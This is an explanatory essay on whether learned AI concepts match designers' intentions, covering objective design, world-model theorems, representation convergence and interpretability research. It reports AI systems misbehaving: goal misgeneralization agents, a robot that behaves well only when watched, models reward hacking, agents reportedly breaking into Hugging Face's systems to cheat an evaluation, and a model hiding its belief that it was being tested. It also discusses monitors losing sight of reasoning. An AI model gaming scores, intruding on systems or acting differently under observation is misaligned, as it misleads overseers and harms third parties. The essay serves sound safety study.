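When designers can't name the omitted variable and measure it, the best evidence may be the source of the gains in score. If the robot cleans more because it has stopped driving in circles, the improvement has taken nothing away from anything else. If its routes are already efficient and the score keeps rising, it is probably cleaning for extra hours that were taken from something else. Designers can list the resources that the system shares with other things people care about, such as power, time, space and attention,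 without knowing what all those things are. For example, a recommendation system that gains viewing time must be taking it from something else in the users' day.

Designers can also deliberately leave out a variable they care about. They could train one version of the robot on a score that excludes noise and see whether it becomes noisier as its score rises. If optimizing the score makes several of these omitted variables worse, it is probably also harming some that the designers never thought of.

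Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, analyze tests with held-out requirements mathematically. They represent what people want as a large population of specific requirements, each with its own measure of failure from 0 to 1, range of situations and limit on acceptable failure. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare hazards. A car could improve its average score by doing better on the first while doing worse on the second. With separate limits, doing better than necessary on one requirement can't make up for failing another.

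Their simplest test draws new requirements at random and accepts the system only if it passes all of them. Suppose designers want to rule out a system that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on more than 5 per cent of requirements. The test needs 120 requirements with 35 trials each, or 4,200 trials, to ensure that such a system passes at most 5 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold of 5 per cent of requirements to 1 per cent would take 600 requirements and 21,000 trials. Running this many trials is manageable for software, but less so for a robot that may break vases during them.

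The guarantee holds only for the population that the requirements came from. If nobody's list includes anything like a solvent weakening the floorboards, the robot can pass every test while the floor rots. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also require designers to finalize the system before testing it. A system that keeps learning after the test and finds a new way to move hours from the plants to the floor has to be tested again.

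## Second point of disagreement: whether learned concepts match the designers'

If designers discover that a robot endangers vases when it cleans fast, they can add a penalty for broken vases. The penalty works only if the robot has a concept of a vase, applies it in unfamiliar rooms to the objects the designers would call vases, and acts on that concept rather than on something that was only correlated with vases in training. A robot can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, it may predict perfectly how vases fall but not count a glass jug full of tulips as a vase. It may also classify exactly the same objects as vases as its owner does, but steer around them only when someone is watching.

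### What a competent agent has to know

The natural latents theorem compares two agents that already have good predictive models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently skilled agent must have such a model. Their agent can fully observe its world, which has a finite number of states, and people can give it many different goals. A goal might be to reach one state and then another, or else to complete some other sequence. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent is sufficiently skilled if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

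The agent's choices between goals then reveal how its world behaves. Suppose someone wants to know how likely a rubber vase is to fall over when the robot nudges it. They tell the robot to nudge the vase 100 times and either have it fall at most k times or have it fall more than k times. The robot's first move commits it to one of the two. If the true chance is 0.3, a competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is well below 30 and "at most k" when k is well above 30, so the point where it switches gives the chance away. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a true probability P satisfies

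|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent that can handle goals of depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.2, this puts the estimate of 0.3 within about 0.07 of the truth. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If an event happens once in a thousand tries, the same agent's estimate can be off by 0.005, five times the event's probability, so the agent may behave as if the event never happens. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal at one-step goals.

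The method was tested on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The vase in the example is rubber because the theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and no robot can restore a broken porcelain vase. The theorem also assumes that the agent is good at goals that concern the vase, which a robot whose tasks are all about dust doesn't have to be.

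*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent sees everything and does well on every goal, and requires only that it do well on average over some set of tests. Suppose the robot once saw its owner glue a vase back together, and the vase now looks the same as one that never broke. The robot has to bet on whether a nudge will break the vase in front of it. The chance is 0.9 for a glued vase and 0.1 for a sound one, so a robot that remembers which is which wins 90 per cent of the time. If the robot's memory doesn't record the glue, it has to bet the same way on both, and it falls short of the best possible result by 44 per cent on average, however it bets.

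This forces the robot to remember the glue only if such bets are a large part of its tests. If 1 per cent of the tests concern vases, forgetting the glue adds 0.44 per cent to its average shortfall, which designers who accept a shortfall of 1 per cent might never notice. Nayebi concludes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will draw distinctions that are "never tested by the goals". Designers who leave vases out of the objective have probably left them out of the tests too, so the theorems give no assurance about the concepts they forgot. Designers have more reason for confidence in a general-purpose system, because its training probably includes many tasks that involve household objects.

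### Different models behind the same experience

We can know that an agent has a model of the world without knowing which one. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study this from the perspective of engineers who build simulated worlds to test AI agents before release. They define an agent's *interface* as the probability of each sequence of outcomes it could receive, given each sequence of actions it could take. A world model is any hidden process that produces those probabilities, and many different processes can produce the same ones.

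Suppose a robot's only sensor measures dust. One simulator records whether a vase in the room is whole, and another has no vase. If the vase never affects the dust readings or the robot's movements, both simulators give the robot the same experience, and even a superintelligent robot couldn't tell which it was in. Rosas and colleagues suggest leaving out details that make no difference to the agent, so engineers who want a simpler simulator could omit the vase. But a robot tested without a vase could pass every test and still break vases in a real room. Engineers who care about the vase have to include it among the recorded outcomes even if the robot can't perceive it.

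Rosas and colleagues also find a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. Some of the most compact models use quasi-probabilities, which can be negative even though the model's predictions are ordinary probabilities. A state with a probability of −0.2 can't be read as a way the world might be. A system under pressure to save memory could in principle learn a model that predicts well but has no parts that correspond to human concepts.

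Rosas and colleagues show that every model an agent could compute in real time reduces to one canonical model, which treats two histories as the same if they lead to the same predictions. In a related result, Nayebi proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither agent's memory contains distinctions the tests don't require, then relabelling turns one memory into the other. Designers would like a similar result relating a robot's concepts to their own, but they and the robot haven't faced the same tests, and a large neural network has room for many distinctions it doesn't need.

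Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks whose variables are used in a model extracted from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues' method uses the experimenter's, since the experimenter starts with a list of states and writes the goals in terms of them. Designers can use the method to learn what a robot's behaviour implies about vases, but not to discover a feature they have no name for. Levine adds that theorems of this type don't establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

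### Do separately trained networks agree?

Researchers can look for shared concepts directly by comparing networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input. One network's list can't be compared directly with another's, so researchers check whether inputs that have similar lists in one network also have similar lists in the other. Huh and colleagues found that the more capable a language model was, the more closely the similarities among its representations of captions matched those among vision models' representations of the corresponding pictures.

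*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes part of that trend to the measurements. Larger networks use longer lists of numbers, and with a limited number of inputs, long lists look somewhat alike even if they are unrelated. Larger networks also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher when there are more pairs.

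Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs, so that each picture was matched with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole comparison many times. They then counted only the similarity above what shuffling almost always produced. For example, if two networks score 0.5 out of 1 and shuffled inputs reach 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text, and checked how strongly similarity rose with the language model's capability:

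| What the measure compares | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Overall arrangement of the inputs (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Overall shape, after fitting one arrangement to the other (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Which ten inputs are nearest to each input (mKNN) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models are therefore more similar in which things they represent as most alike. But Gröger and colleagues found no such similarity in the distances between neighbouring things, and little evidence that the overall arrangement converges. They got the same pattern when they replaced the pictures with videos.

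*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), a reply, finds more agreement between networks than that. In its tests, the pattern of relations across the whole set of inputs also converges, even after correction, and agreement weakens as the measure requires distances to match more closely. The two papers still disagree about large-scale structure, but both find that networks share relations more than exact distances.

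Representations can also be similar for reasons other than shared concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that hard problems make language models spread their attention thinly over the text, which makes different models' representations look alike. A high similarity score on such problems might only mean that the models have the same kind of difficulty with them.

The evidence for everyday concepts is still fairly encouraging. A network that has learned from ordinary pictures or text will probably represent vases as more similar to jugs than to dogs. But people took those pictures and wrote that text, so the network's agreement with human concepts is weaker evidence about a robot that has learned mainly from its own dust sensor.

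### Concepts that people don't have yet

A system may also have useful concepts that its designers lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal representations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse ones. They kept patterns that appeared more in AlphaZero's games than in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from example positions.

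The researchers then tested whether people could learn these concepts too. Four leading grandmasters solved a set of puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new set. With so few players and no comparison group, practice could explain part of the gain, but the study suggests that people can learn at least some concepts that no human had named.

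This should make designers less pessimistic about asking people to judge new features, but chess is an unusually favourable case. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so a grandmaster who understands AlphaZero's idea also sees why it is good. An owner who learned to recognize a new pattern in household dust would still have to decide whether to care about it. The grandmasters were also among the best students anyone could find. They learned from examples, and a player who finds the right move in a dozen positions may still not apply the concept to exactly the same positions as AlphaZero.

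### Where the boundary falls

Learning to predict accurately does little to make a system draw a concept's boundary where people do. A glass jug breaks if it falls on a stone floor, whether or not anyone calls it a vase. A robot that classifies jugs differently from its owner can predict this just as well, so theorems about predictive skill can't rule out such a difference.

Measures of similarity between networks don't rule out a mismatch between learned concepts and the designers'. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the *disjunction problem* from philosophy of mind. If an internal state occurs when a creature sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night, the state could represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it could represent "horse or cow on a dark night", with no mistakes. Methods that measure which representations vary together, such as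 those behind the Platonic hypothesis, can't distinguish these two interpretations.

The same applies to vases. In a row of objects that changes gradually from a tall vase to a carafe, a jug and a mug, the robot and its owner may agree about which objects are most alike, but the robot may stop counting them as vases at the carafe and the owner only at the jug. They would get a perfect score for shared neighbours but disagree about whether the robot loses 10 points for breaking the carafe.

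An older experiment shows how training can leave the boundary of a concept undefined. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, because the target was both yellow and a line.

If a test finds that the robot and its owner agree about all 300 objects drawn at random from the rooms where it works, the designers can be about 95 per cent confident that the two disagree about fewer than 1 in 100 such objects. As with Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's tests, this guarantee covers only cases like those in the sample. Designers would learn more about the boundary from borderline cases, such as a row of vases with finer and finer cracks, but they would have to think of cracks before they could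 test for them.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that a better way to test what a representation is about would be to examine how the system uses it in tasks. For example, a robot that slows down near carafes is treating them as fragile, regardless of the similarity scores.

### Having a concept and acting on it

The CoinRun agent ran to the right instead of fetching the coin because both earned the same reward in training. In another game from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents earned reward by opening chests and needed a key for each one. There were more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys later outnumbered chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. A cleaning robot that often had to recharge before it could work might likewise come to seek out the charger for its own sake.

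These small agents may have lacked the concepts they needed, but that explanation is less plausible for recent language models. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI systems, examines models that get a high score in ways their designers didn't want. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and built *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect it while the model runs. They mention an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

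The designers wanted the models to solve the tasks, but the models' behaviour tracked the score instead. If the signal means what Goodfire's title suggests, the models' internal activity distinguished cheating from honest work while they cheated. In that case, better concepts wouldn't have helped, because the models already had the relevant one. However, the disjunction problem is a reason for some caution about that reading. A signal that accompanies cheating might represent something narrower, such as "the answer is available somewhere in these files". Such a signal would still be good for detecting cheating, but having it wouldn't amount to knowing that the designers would object.

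*Convergence Without Understanding* finds a similar gap in ordinary reasoning. The researchers removed the parts of language models' representations that are shared across different models and checked whether the models' answers changed. They concluded that the shared parts contain task-relevant information that the models don't use. A designer who finds a representation of "vase" inside a robot therefore can't assume that the robot's route depends on it.

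Watching the robot often won't show whether its concepts match the designers'. Levine points out that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goals from its beliefs, as was the case with Jones's choices. A robot that drives around a vase may have the goal of protecting it, or may expect a collision to drain its battery.

Designers can learn more by changing the situation. A robot that avoids vases to save power should drive straight through a paper vase if pushing it aside takes little power. Richens and colleagues describe a common way to intervene inside the system, in which researchers change an internal representation and check whether the system acts as if the world had changed. If altering the robot's "fragile" signal makes the robot steer around a cushion, the signal affects its route. If the route doesn't change, the robot may be storing the information without using it, or the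 researchers may have changed the wrong signal.

### How much researchers can read

In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a change of direction for Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly aimed to understand fully how networks work by breaking them into interpretable components. This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

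One reason for Anthropic's change is that what models write is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a system's thinking happens internally, its designers have to look inside it to learn which concepts it uses.

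Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language than explaining it completely. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes a piece of the original model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. This improves on asking a second model to describe the activity, because a fluent description that omits something important gives a poor reconstruction. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it, and they confirmed their findings by other methods.

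However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. If the two copies came to use "vase" for anything tall and breakable, the reconstructions could be excellent while a human reader misunderstood which objects the word covers.

Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, identify single concepts that a model is representing partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. The lens outputs words from the model's vocabulary, so it is better suited to detecting a concept like "vase" than a feature nobody has named.

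Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding networks in full. Cammarata argues in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field gave up too early on studying individual neurons. In an early image model, almost no neuron in the last layer made sense to people, and one well-known neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together to save space. Cammarata instead blames ordinary design problems and weak tools for the confusion, and reports that with common improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If the same is true of the largest systems, as Cammarata believes, finding learned features will become much easier. But a neuron that is easy to describe from typical examples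 may still respond unexpectedly to other objects, such as a carafe.

Designers can supplement these tools with evidence from behaviour. Nayebi shows how to measure the probability an agent acts on, by letting it choose between a bet on an event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced, and an agent that always picks the better bet, the typical error is at most 0.05. This method could reveal that a robot expects a vase to break on a route it has described as safe. But it depends on the robot trying to win the bets, and designers can't assume that of a system that already cheats on tests.

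Lindsey's team uses text-based tools in monitors for Anthropic's deployed models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. On present evidence, designers who want to add vases to an objective can reasonably expect a large model trained on human data to represent vases, and can often check that it does. They have little reason to assume that the model will classify unfamiliar cases as they would, so they should test the borderline ones they can think of. Even if its concept matches theirs perfectly, the robot may not act on it. The best available check is to change the vase, or the robot's representation of it, and see whether the robot takes a different route.
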